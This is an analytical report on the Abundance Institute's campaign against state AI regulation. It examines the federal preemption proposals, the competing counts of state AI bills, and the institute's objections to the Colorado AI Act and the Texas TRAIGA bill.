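# The Abundance Institute's count and critique of state AI bills

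## What is the Abundance Institute, and why does it oppose most state AI laws?

The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit in Salt Lake City, Utah, that argues for light regulation of new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) and energy. In 2024 and 2025, its staff publicly opposed a series of state AI bills. State lawmakers were introducing hundreds of AI bills, and Congress had passed no general AI law. The staff wanted Congress to override most state AI legislation.

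The Abundance Institute was founded in 2024, according to its LinkedIn page. Its founder and chief executive, Chris Koopman, is a lawyer. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman* page, he directed technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and then became executive director of the Center for Growth and Opportunity, at Utah State University. Koopman's model for AI is the early World Wide Web, which in his account flourished because government left it alone. "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet," he says in the University of Utah's profile *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, which puts the staff at 12. Deseret News (2025) reported the institute's partnership with the university in March of that year.

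Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy, has presented the institute's case to Congress and the White House. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* page describes him as a lawyer, computer scientist, founding member of the institute and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* page also lists positions at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute, both in the philanthropic network of the industrialist Charles Koch. A third colleague, Taylor Barkley, made the argument to state legislators in Montana. The institute asks the public for tax-deductible gifts on the donation site Every.org, but neither that nor Chilson's past employment shows who its larger donors are. Chilson's congressional testimony and comments to the White House state that the views are the authors'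 own, so the positions below are those of the people who signed them.

After a legislator introduces a state bill, a committee hears it or, more often, lets it die. To become law, the bill must win a majority in each chamber on identical text, and then the governor must sign it or legislators must override a veto. The law may still not bind anyone for a year or more, because legislators often set a later effective date, an agency may have to write rules, and the state attorney general or private plaintiffs have to bring cases to enforce it.

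Federal law can preempt a state law at any point after the state law is enacted. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find "implied" preemption where a state law obstructs a federal scheme. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which also blocks stricter state rules. Much of the argument over AI is about which of these Congress should choose.

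### The argument about models, costs and the strictest state

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Chilson and Josh Smith, the institute's energy policy lead, answered on March 14, and Chilson presented the same ideas to a House Judiciary subcommittee on April 2.

The Abundance Institute distinguishes between a model and its use. The same language model can draft a lesson plan, screen a job applicant or write a scam email, and its developer usually doesn't control which. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, therefore called models "general-purpose software" that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose. On this view, the law should bind the hospital, employer or scammer using the model. If it binds the developer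 instead, they predicted, developers will weaken their models to guard against every possible misuse, steer them away from touchy topics and viewpoints, and leave the field to companies that can afford the lawsuits. As an example of a good law, they cited New York's law on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people), which punishes those who make and spread harmful fakes but not the makers of image generators.

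The New York example supports their premise less than they suggest. It shows legislators punishing users for one kind of harm that the user plainly intends. It has little bearing on a hiring tool that discriminates without anyone intending it to, where the employer may be unable to see the fault and the developer could have tested for it. The premise is even weaker for the most capable models, because if a model can help a stranger build a weapon, a rule on use is applied only after the model has been misused.

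Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, also argued that only the largest firms can keep up with the cost of complying with many different state laws. The paper relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms tend to shape regulation and use it to keep rivals out. Compliance costs also favor established firms because much of the expense is fixed. If a state law required $100,000 of legal work from every AI company (an invented figure), that would be 10% of revenue for a startup with sales of $1 million, but 0.001% for a company with sales of $10 billion. Different laws in many states would multiply the expense, and Chilson cited a count of more than 900 state AI bills already pending that spring.

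The reasoning is sound, but the testimony contains no measured cost of complying with any state AI law. Some large companies also don't behave as Stigler's theory would suggest. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both supported a ten-year halt to state AI regulation (Fortune, 2025), though a big firm may want weak rules everywhere for reasons unrelated to helping startups. Lawmakers can also address the fixed-cost problem without removing the law by exempting small companies or giving them lighter duties.

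In 2025 Chilson complained only in passing about state rules that reach beyond state borders. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) argues more fully that the strictest state's rules could become the national standard, because a company trains a model in one state and deploys it in all of them. If California, Colorado and North Carolina impose different duties on developers, companies might have to follow the most restrictive set everywhere, even though voters in other states had no say in it.

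This is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork, which Chilson makes in the same article. If companies build to the toughest rule, they face one standard, and most of the cost of fragmentation goes away, leaving an objection about democracy. Companies face both problems together only where obeying one state's law means breaking another's, or where each state requires its own paperwork. In describing the patchwork for the White House, Chilson and Smith noted that many states were considering bills similar to Colorado's. In the next sentence they called the rules "conflicting", but they did not name any two state laws that a company could not obey at once.

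### How defenders of state laws answered

Much of the reply dates from May 2025, when the House of Representatives was considering a budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, technology-neutral laws that treated AI like anything else, uniform cost-based fees and criminal penalties.

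Tabin (2025), in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, told a Vermont House committee that states would still lose their rules on algorithmic bias, disclosure requirements, consumer protections for AI services and quite possibly laws on children and social media. The conference, a bipartisan body that represents state legislatures, wanted a strong federal baseline that states could add to as the technology changed. This would leave in place the stricter state laws that Chilson wants removed.

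A bipartisan group in the California Legislature (2025) made more concessions. Writing to House leaders, they acknowledged "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'" and supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk systems. But they objected that the moratorium would replace state law with nothing, and noted that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover spell-check, robot vacuums and chatbots that pose as doctors. They also raised a constitutional objection based on *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. They argued that Congress may displace state law by regulating AI companies, but may not simply forbid states to regulate them. This argument is contestable because the same opinion accepts the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airline prices. The Court read that act as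 giving airlines a right to operate free of such rules, and a court could read an AI moratorium the same way.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, disputed the claim that regulation holds back innovation. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), submitted to another House Judiciary subcommittee that September, he argued that if Congress had barred states from regulating the internet, Americans would lack mandatory privacy policies, notices of data breaches, bans on employers demanding social media passwords, and limits on facial recognition without consent. Silicon Valley boomed under these laws, and Richards credited them with part of the boom because people use technology they trust. Since AI's harms are still poorly understood, he argued, Congress should let states experiment, then legislate once it can see what works.

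Richards's history shows that state lawmaking and rapid growth can go together, though not that one caused the other. The assertion that people would still be afraid to enter a credit card number online without state law comes with no evidence. But the history is still a problem for Chilson. In the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes a thriving industry in which American AI startups had raised more than $97 billion in a year. The California legislators count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in their state, and California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Chilson can answer with a forecast, which may be right, that the damage will come from bills much broader than the laws already in force.

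### What the institute wants instead

Chilson asked Congress in testimony to preempt "restrictive" state AI regulations, not state laws that favor AI. Chilson also proposed protections for developers. A "negative liability" law would limit the liability of general-purpose model developers for damage that third parties do with their models. A safe harbor would exempt developers who followed a few light practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements. Chilson also wanted Congress to distinguish developers from deployers in liability law and to open more federal data for training models.

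The most ambitious item is a right to compute, under which government could restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that discriminate by race or censor speech by its content, and few such laws survive it. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, but a state defending a restriction on the use of AI hardware or software would have to prove that it needed the restriction. Montana enacted such a right in 2025, and its bill is the institute's favorite model. According to its title, the bill also required shutdowns of critical infrastructure under AI control.

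Barkley (2025), in *AI*, a slide deck of November 12 for Montana legislators, sorted state policies into those to follow and those not to. The list to avoid included:

- New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools
- the Colorado AI Act
- California's SB 53, on the most advanced models
- the bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois
- New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting a decision
- two Michigan bills, California's AB 1064 and "hundreds more"

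Barkley recommended the right to compute ("DONE in MT!"), bans on discriminatory taxes on AI, and Utah's AI policy act, which lets companies negotiate temporary relief from regulation while they test products. Barkley also recommended two narrow deepfake measures, one on child sexual abuse material and the other on intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The last recommendation was a bill to clarify that existing discrimination law applies regardless of the technology used.

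The dividing line is clearest for AI therapy. Barkley objected to outright bans but not to Utah's regulation, so Barkley does not oppose all state action, or even all rules for one sensitive use. Barkley said a law should solve an actual problem and stay limited in scope. That test is reasonable, but a supporter of Local Law 144 would say the law meets it, because biased hiring is an actual problem and the law covers only hiring tools.

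### The federal effort, from the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The moratorium passed the House but failed in the Senate in July 2025, after opposition from both parties. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. On December 11, President Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365. The table compares the order's main terms, as summarized in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), with what Chilson and Smith had proposed nine months earlier. BEAD is a federal program that pays for broadband, and the CHIPS Act subsidizes semiconductor plants. The "dormant commerce clause" is a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade,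 even where Congress has passed no law.

| Proposal of March 2025 | Reported terms of the December 2025 order |
|---|---|
| Declare a single, light-touch national regime for AI | Similar aim: a national framework for AI regulation |
| Regulate uses of AI, not models | None reported |
| Have agencies advise when state AI rules would cost a state federal money, including CHIPS Act and BEAD funds | States with "onerous" AI laws lose eligibility for BEAD money not tied to building networks |
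| Speed up federal permits in AI-friendly states | None reported |
| Exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that hinder their work | None reported |
| Have the FTC comment on state bills' effects on competition | None reported |
| Have the attorney general support a private dormant commerce clause suit | The attorney general forms a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws |

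The order overlaps with what Chilson and Smith had requested on funding and lawsuits, but it went further on both. They had asked for guidance on funding and for help to a private plaintiff. The president imposed a condition on funding and set up the government's own team of litigators. The overlap doesn't show that the institute shaped the order. Its staff were answering an open call for comments on a different document, and officials who wanted leverage over states without a new statute had few other options.

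The order did not stop the states either. Six months later, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had argued from the start that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

On March 20, 2026, the White House went back to Congress with a four-page legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC said it offered little protection. Chilson defended it in April as a "term sheet," the outline that parties to a deal exchange before drafting a contract. Six of its seven sections cover subjects other than the national standard, such as child safety, fraud and intellectual property, and it would leave states their generally applicable laws, their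 zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Critics called the plan immunity for AI companies and likened it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Chilson replied that Section 230 reduced liability under existing law, while the framework would only stop states from creating new duties.

That fairly describes the framework as Chilson presents it, but it works less well as an answer for Chilson's own program. The negative liability law in the 2025 testimony would limit developers' liability for harm that other people do with their products, and Section 230 is the obvious precedent.

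Congress has since moved toward a narrower bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that paired duties for large developers with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they drew a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, from that draft. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for deployers, protections for minors and general law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, which partly addresses Chilson's worry about small firms.

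The FTC tried another approach that month, seeking comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to preempt state law. By late November 2026 Congress had still passed no preemption statute, and Trahan was calling for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act would stand. Broadband Breakfast expects that version to lead when a Democratic House takes over in January. Floor preemption is close to what the state legislatures' conference asked for in 2025, and it would still let the strictest state set the standard others follow. Democrats will hold the Senate too, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the election, though a federal standard may now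 be achievable.

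## How many state AI bills were there, and what do the counts show?

The institute's evidence for a coming patchwork of state laws was mostly the number of bills. On March 14, 2025, Chilson and Smith told the White House that state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills at the end of February, and that the total would "probably top 1000 by the end of state sessions." On April 2, Chilson told the House subcommittee that more than 900 "bills regulating AI" had appeared since the year's sessions began.

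Both documents cite MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills for its clients and publishes a running total of those related to AI. Neither document mentions a count by the institute itself or gives a total for 2024. Because the figures are MultiState's, their meaning depends on what it counts.

### What MultiState counts

MultiState openly uses a broad definition. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes the total as "an amalgamation of many different perspectives" on AI policy, because clients care about different bills for different reasons. The total includes bills on generative AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition, as well as bills that set up study committees, pay for AI education or create regulatory sandboxes. It also includes right-to-compute bills, so it counts the Montana bill that became the institute's favorite AI law.

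Deepfakes are the largest topic. In the summer of 2025, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 301 deepfake bills out of a total of 1,080, or 28%. Another 83 concerned health care and 64 concerned state agencies' own use of AI. Barkley later recommended two kinds of deepfake law to Montana, so the institute's staff might have supported some of the deepfake bills.

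Chilson wrote "bills regulating AI" where MultiState writes "AI-related," which turned a measure of legislators' interest into a measure of regulation. Chilson conceded that the bills ranged from "helpful and targeted" to "broad and onerous," but said in the next sentence of the testimony that the bills do not help the United States benefit from AI, or may actively undermine its ability to do so, with no exception for the helpful ones.

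Companion bills also inflate MultiState's total a little. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce two matching bills to enact one law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills introduced but only one law enacted, which makes the success rate look slightly lower than it is.

The totals for 2024 are harder to reconcile. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* that 762 AI measures were pending in 45 states, citing "one legislative tracking system" that it didn't name. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page later listed 635 state bills for the year, also in 45 states, and 107 bills in Congress, for a total of 742. R Street's figure probably included federal bills too, which would explain most of the gap. Its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook*, published in spring 2024,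 had reported 685 pending bills from "one tracking system", including 102 federal bills.

That leaves a difference of 20. MultiState may have removed some bills from its list before the end of the year, since Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in '24* (2024) reports that the firm was tracking nearly 650 state bills around midyear, more than its final total. This is a guess, because R Street's source is unnamed. BSA, a software industry group, combined its own tracking with other sources and got higher counts. Its *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* reports almost 700 state bills and 113 new laws, compared with MultiState's 99 laws.

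### From 1,136 bills to 26 mandates

By November 21, 2025, MultiState had counted 1,136 AI-related bills for the year, and 136 of them (12.0%) had become law. The firm's article gives 10%, apparently by mistake. Only 26 of the new laws (19%) placed a specific mandate on private companies that develop or deploy AI. Those 26 were 2.3% of all the bills.

Of the other 110 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Another 19 bound only government bodies, and 26 contained no mandate. This division is slightly imprecise, because a few of the deepfake laws also put duties on companies. A Texas law, for example, gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

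Most of the 26 mandates are narrow. One California law requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. Oregon reserved certain nursing titles for humans, and Nevada barred public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in a disaster. MultiState classed five of the 26 as broad, and one of those only extended Utah's AI policy act, which Barkley recommends as a model.

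Fifteen of the 26 are narrow rules for deployers, such as insurers that use AI to review medical claims. At least in form, they fit Chilson's preference for regulating uses instead of models. Chilson could still object that a particular rule is unnecessary or badly drafted, but the total isn't evidence of that, and judging it requires reading the law.

The year's last few laws hardly changed the proportions. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives final figures of 1,208 bills, 144 laws and 28 laws with private-sector mandates. Those 28 are again 2.3% of the bills. The late additions included New York's RAISE Act, one of the two laws on frontier models that made headlines that year, but it counts the same in that percentage as Oregon's rule on nursing titles.

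### Narrower counts

Other organizations have tried to count only the bills that matter to their readers. CAID, a research group at the University of Denver, separates "core" AI bills from those in which AI is secondary. It searches bill text for about 128 word patterns and dropped 36 others, including "data" and "temperature," because they were too generic. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports the National Conference of State Legislatures' tally of bills aimed at the private sector.

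Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) wrote *The State of State AI* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy. They counted bills likely to create compliance work for companies. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, update criminal law, or deal with subjects such as elections, housing and agriculture, but included rules for government agencies that would probably affect private vendors.

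The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) uses even stricter criteria. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) omits bills that apply only to government or to a single industry. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, reports the tracker's July 2025 figure.

| Source of the count | Bills in 2025 | What it covers |
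|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | Anything related to AI |
| CAID | 657 | AI is the main subject |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | 589 | Private-sector AI |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | Likely effect, direct or indirect, on companies that develop or deploy AI |
| IAPP tracker, in July | 56 | Private organizations across industries |

The IAPP's count of 56 bills is too low to test the institute's complaint, because its tracker omits single-industry bills, some of which supporters of deregulation also fear. For example, it would leave out the bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois, which are on Barkley's list of laws to avoid. Winters and Weiland nevertheless describe the tracker as a list of the bills that supporters of deregulation fear, and add that only six of them had passed.

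The count of 210 better fits Chilson's worry about duties on companies, though it needs some trimming. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), 76.2% of those bills, or about 160, set obligations for industry. Roughly 38 of the 160 concern liability and accountability, a category that also includes sandboxes and legal defenses for companies, which the institute's staff tend to like. Dropping that whole category leaves about 120. By this rough estimate, there were still a lot of bills in 2025 that would have imposed such duties, between 120 and 160, or 10% to 13% of MultiState's total.

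Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, gives a lower estimate. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Ball called the figure of 1,000 accurate but wrote that "only several dozen bills" were "substantively regulatory." Ball published no list to support the estimate. It still carries weight because Ball, an early critic of state AI bills, wants Congress to preempt many of them, and a higher number would have helped that case.

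### Adler's breakdown of the "1,000+" bills

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the most direct challenge to the number during the debate over the moratorium. Adler first asked online, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of the bills were copies of one another, how onerous they were, and how many had passed. When nobody produced a full answer, Adler examined bills directly, reviewed other people's analyses, and published the results in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*.

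Adler judged that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90% did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers, and some of those helped the industry. Starting from 1,000 bills, that leaves about 600 about AI and 60 with requirements for developers. Adler estimated that about 80% of all state bills fail, which would reduce the 60 to about a dozen laws. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so of the bills proposed in a given year mattered for the development of frontier models.

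Adler's shares are round numbers, but other counts roughly agree with them. CAID's 657 core bills are 54% of MultiState's final total, which leaves 46% with AI as a side issue or less, not far from Adler's 40%. MultiState's November list contains ten laws with mandates that apply to developers, close to the dozen that Adler's shares imply. The two lists of bills aren't identical, so neither comparison is exact.

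Adler's breakdown is weak in its focus on developers. A bill that requires hospitals or employers to audit their AI tools falls into Adler's 90%, but it also imposes a cost on them and may lead them to buy fewer tools. The breakdown answers the claim that a thousand bills threatened the companies building frontier models, but it is less useful against the claim that state laws will slow AI adoption, which the institute also makes.

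### The comparison with all state bills

Winters and Weiland compared the figure of 1,000 AI bills with the nearly 250,000 bills that state legislators had introduced on all subjects in the previous legislative year. AI bills would be about 0.4% of that total. This puts the figure in proportion, but it doesn't measure the burden on anyone, because a chatbot company has to obey the laws that apply to chatbots, whatever share of the total they make up.

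The Abundance Institute's other figures come from a database at Vanderbilt University's AI law lab, which listed 1,065 AI bills active in 2025 as of August 11. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%. Three months later, MultiState counted slightly more bills but only 136 laws, so the two trackers can't be listing the same things, even though both count about 1,000 bills. Success rates of 12% and 21% are both quoted for 2025, so anyone who cites one should name the tracker it came from.

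Winters and Weiland also found that states Donald Trump carried in 2024 accounted for 42% of the bills and 62% of the laws. This partly answers the complaint that a few Democratic states are writing the nation's AI rules. But if it is misleading for Chilson to count a study committee as regulation, it is also misleading to give North Dakota's laws and California's equal weight when judging who sets national policy.

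### The best case for the big number

Chilson and Smith's forecast came true. MultiState's total passed 1,000 by the summer and ended the year above 1,200. The forecast was not very risky, since there were already 700 bills by the end of February, and it covered only introductions. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills introduced rose by 90%, while the number of AI laws enacted rose by 45%, from 99 to 144.

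A stronger defense is that the failure rate doesn't matter if, as Chilson argues, the strictest state can set the standard for all fifty. A single law can be expensive regardless of how many other bills there are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered three bills on frontier models the most significant of the proposals it discussed. A Lawfare article warned that if even a handful of states copied the RAISE Act, AI labs would hire different auditors in different states to apply different standards.

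That argument is a good reason not to be reassured by the 2.3%, and also not to cite the thousand bills. If the danger lies in a few laws from California and New York, critics can name those laws and estimate what they cost. The Lawfare article instead goes on to call the RAISE Act "just one out of 1,000 bills," as if the other 999 were similar. Adler asked critics who believe the bills contradict each other to identify the contradictions, which Chilson and Smith had not done.

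Bills may show where the law is heading, since legislators often reintroduce failed ones, but the record for 2025 is mixed. Bills modeled on Colorado's law appeared in nearly 20 states, by Ball's count, and no state enacted one that year. By the summer, governors had signed 68 of 301 deepfake bills (23%) and 9 of 83 health care bills (11%), according to MultiState. Many bills on one topic may be followed by many laws or none, and the combined total doesn't separate the two cases.

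### The counts in 2026

The bills seem to have changed in 2026 in a way that supports the institute's case. In mid-January, Ball withdrew the earlier reassurance in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), writing that substantive bills had been few enough in past years for one person to cover most of the interesting ones, but that there were now "simply too many of them." The new bills dealt with liability, algorithmic pricing, companion chatbots, child safety and professional licensing, often with several competing approaches to each. A Missouri bill would require anyone who shares an AI-modified image to label it. A Tennessee bill would make it a serious felony to train a model that can form an emotional relationship with a user.

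Ball described three ways that state lawmaking usually turns out. States may converge on one standard, or settle on a few frameworks, with the strictest generally becoming the national rule, as happened with data privacy. Occasionally they produce a true patchwork, which Ball now thought "perhaps even likely." Because Ball had cut the count from 1,000 bills to several dozen, this assessment is better evidence for the institute's case than any running total. But Ball made it at the start of a session, before committees had considered the worst bills.

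Some of the differing state rules are also easier to reconcile than they look. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a reminder to minors every three hours that they should take a break and are talking to AI. A Florida bill that Ball criticizes would require a notice every hour that the chatbot is not human. A company could satisfy both with one hourly message. Users might hate hourly messages, as Ball plainly does, but the problem would come from the strictest rule rather than from a conflict between rules.

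The totals kept rising and diverging in 2026. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, records MultiState's March 2026 figure as 1,561 bills in 45 states, already well above the total for all of 2025. That same month, Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of a little over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. In the spring, a speaker on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast put the number at about 500, after deciding to stop tracking bills on deepfakes, election interference and child sexual abuse material. Because all three figures come from real trackers, a critic of state regulation could cite the highest and a defender the lowest.

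Advocates kept using the largest figures available. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* opened with more than 1,500 bills that have an AI "nexus," though it expressed more concern about the spread of bad ideas than about the number of bills. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills as proof that the states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* responded with MultiState's November figures, in which 136 of 1,136 bills had become law and only 26 directly regulated AI companies. Those figures covered 2025, so they could not show what the new session would produce.

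Twenty-nine states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The article suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. Legislative calendars may explain part of any drop in the number of states, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The first three all passed AI laws in 2025.

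## What did the institute say against the Colorado and Texas bills, and what became of them?

The Colorado AI Act was the only state law that Chilson and Smith criticized by name in their March 2025 comment to the White House. Similar bills were a small share of state AI bills. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, found the term "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 bills that March, when legislatures had about 900 AI bills pending. These bills drew disproportionate opposition because they covered ordinary businesses, including employers, landlords, banks and insurers that used AI to help make decisions about people.

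### How the Colorado AI Act worked

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored the act, which closely followed a Connecticut bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The act covered high-risk systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision, or was a "substantial factor" in one, about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result. *SB 189*, Rice's comparison of Colorado's old and new rules, lists calculators, spam filters and antivirus programs among the exemptions.

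Suppose a Denver company with 60 employees buys software that ranks job applicants, and a manager interviews the top ten. The software doesn't hire anyone, but it can change who gets hired, so the act would have applied. The vendor, as developer, would have had to tell the company what the software was for, what kind of data it was trained on and how it might discriminate. The company, as deployer, would have needed a risk management policy and a yearly impact assessment that checked for discrimination. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination.

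The company would also have had to tell applicants about the software in advance. If it rejected an applicant, it would have had to give the main reason, explain the software's part in the decision, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human. If it discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had to tell the state attorney general.

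Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that followed its rules was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation and followed a recognized risk framework. Deployers with 50 or fewer full-time employees were exempt from some duties if they met certain conditions.

*A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, points out that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered differential "treatment or impact." If the ranking software marked down gaps in employment and so rejected more women than men, the act could apply even if nobody had intended that. But the company would have broken its duty of care only if it had failed to take reasonable steps against a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.

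### What the Texas bill added

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, circulated a draft Texas version in the autumn of 2024 and filed it as House Bill 1709 on December 23. The draft and the filed bill, the original TRAIGA, shared the Colorado bill's main requirements for high-risk systems: reasonable care, impact assessments, notices and appeals. They added an AI council, duties for distributors, and a regulatory sandbox where companies could test products for up to 36 months. They also covered more kinds of decisions, including those about parole, transportation and elections.

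The Texas bill's largest addition was a list of banned uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. One ban covered any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA's database, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024). Read literally, that ban could outlaw most general-purpose image generators, whatever their developers intended. The institute's argument for regulating uses instead of models is most persuasive against this clause.

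Capriglione had already softened some of the bill before filing it. His draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* required impact assessments twice a year, banned AI that infers emotions without consent, and let individuals sue over the banned uses. The filed bill made the assessments annual and dropped the other two provisions. But it multiplied the ordinary fines by ten, to between $50,000 and $100,000 for each violation a company failed to fix.

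House Bill 1709 was also narrower than Colorado's act in ways its critics seldom mentioned. It counted AI as a substantial factor in a decision only if AI weighed more than any other factor, so software that ranked job applicants would fall outside the bill if the interview counted for more. The bill exempted small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, a group that would probably include a company with 60 employees. It listed employment among the decisions it covered but excluded anyone acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer," so a rejected job applicant might have had no protection.

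### The objection that nobody could implement the law

Chilson and Smith spent one sentence on the Colorado act, calling it a regulation that "no one knows how to implement."

Their footnotes cite Polis's signing letter and the February 2025 report of a state task force. Dean Ball made almost the same complaint that month in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in Hyperdimensional, noting that Colorado had been holding meetings on the law for nearly a year.

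This overstates the evidence. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the task force largely could not agree on how to revise the act, but people can disagree about how to change a law and still know what it requires. An employer could have read the list of duties and started on them. The uncertainty was over which tools counted as a substantial factor and how much care was reasonable.

Still, Attorney General Phil Weiser, the Democrat responsible for enforcing the act, also had serious doubts about it. In 2024, he had joined Polis and Rodriguez in a public letter that promised revisions. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he called the act "a problematic law" and asked the legislature for a year's delay. He argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, that impact assessments can be costly, and that many deployers were unprepared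 for them.

Weiser agreed with Chilson and Smith that Colorado's law was bad, but his remedy was nearly the opposite of the institute's. He wanted deployers only to disclose their use of AI, and would have left any assessments to developers other than startups. Chilson and Smith wanted liability to fall on deployers, not on the developers of general-purpose models.

Chilson made a fuller case on August 21, 2025, as one of 20 signatories to TechFreedom's letter *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)*. The letter asked Colorado to postpone the act until August 2027. The signatories warned that the act could cover everyday, low-risk tools, create recurring paperwork, slow hiring and raise costs, particularly for small and mid-sized businesses. They also said it would put pressure on companies outside Colorado, which is a version of the patchwork argument.

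The point about everyday tools has some merit. Software that only summarizes applications could change a hiring decision, and Colorado's legislators later exempted summarizing tools that don't produce a score or ranking. The point about small businesses is weaker because the letter doesn't mention the relief for deployers with 50 or fewer employees. The letter also doesn't estimate what compliance would cost any company.

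Supporters of the Colorado act valued the breadth that the signatories feared. *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a presentation by a public interest coalition that included unions and the ACLU of Colorado, praised the broad definition of covered systems because it made the law harder to evade. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defended the impact assessments because they require companies to look for problems before an injured person complains. It wanted a stronger act, with private lawsuits and no presumption of reasonable care. Rodriguez was impatient with the warnings, telling Fortune (2024) that critics say every bill will "end the world as we know it."

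### The objections to the Texas bill

Koopman made the institute's case against the Texas bill in the Houston Chronicle article *Could Texas strangle its AI boom before it starts?* on January 24, 2025. Chilson and Smith later cited it to show that Republican-led states were considering laws like Colorado's. In *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, Meyer (2025) reported similar warnings from other critics, who said the bill could stall American progress in AI.

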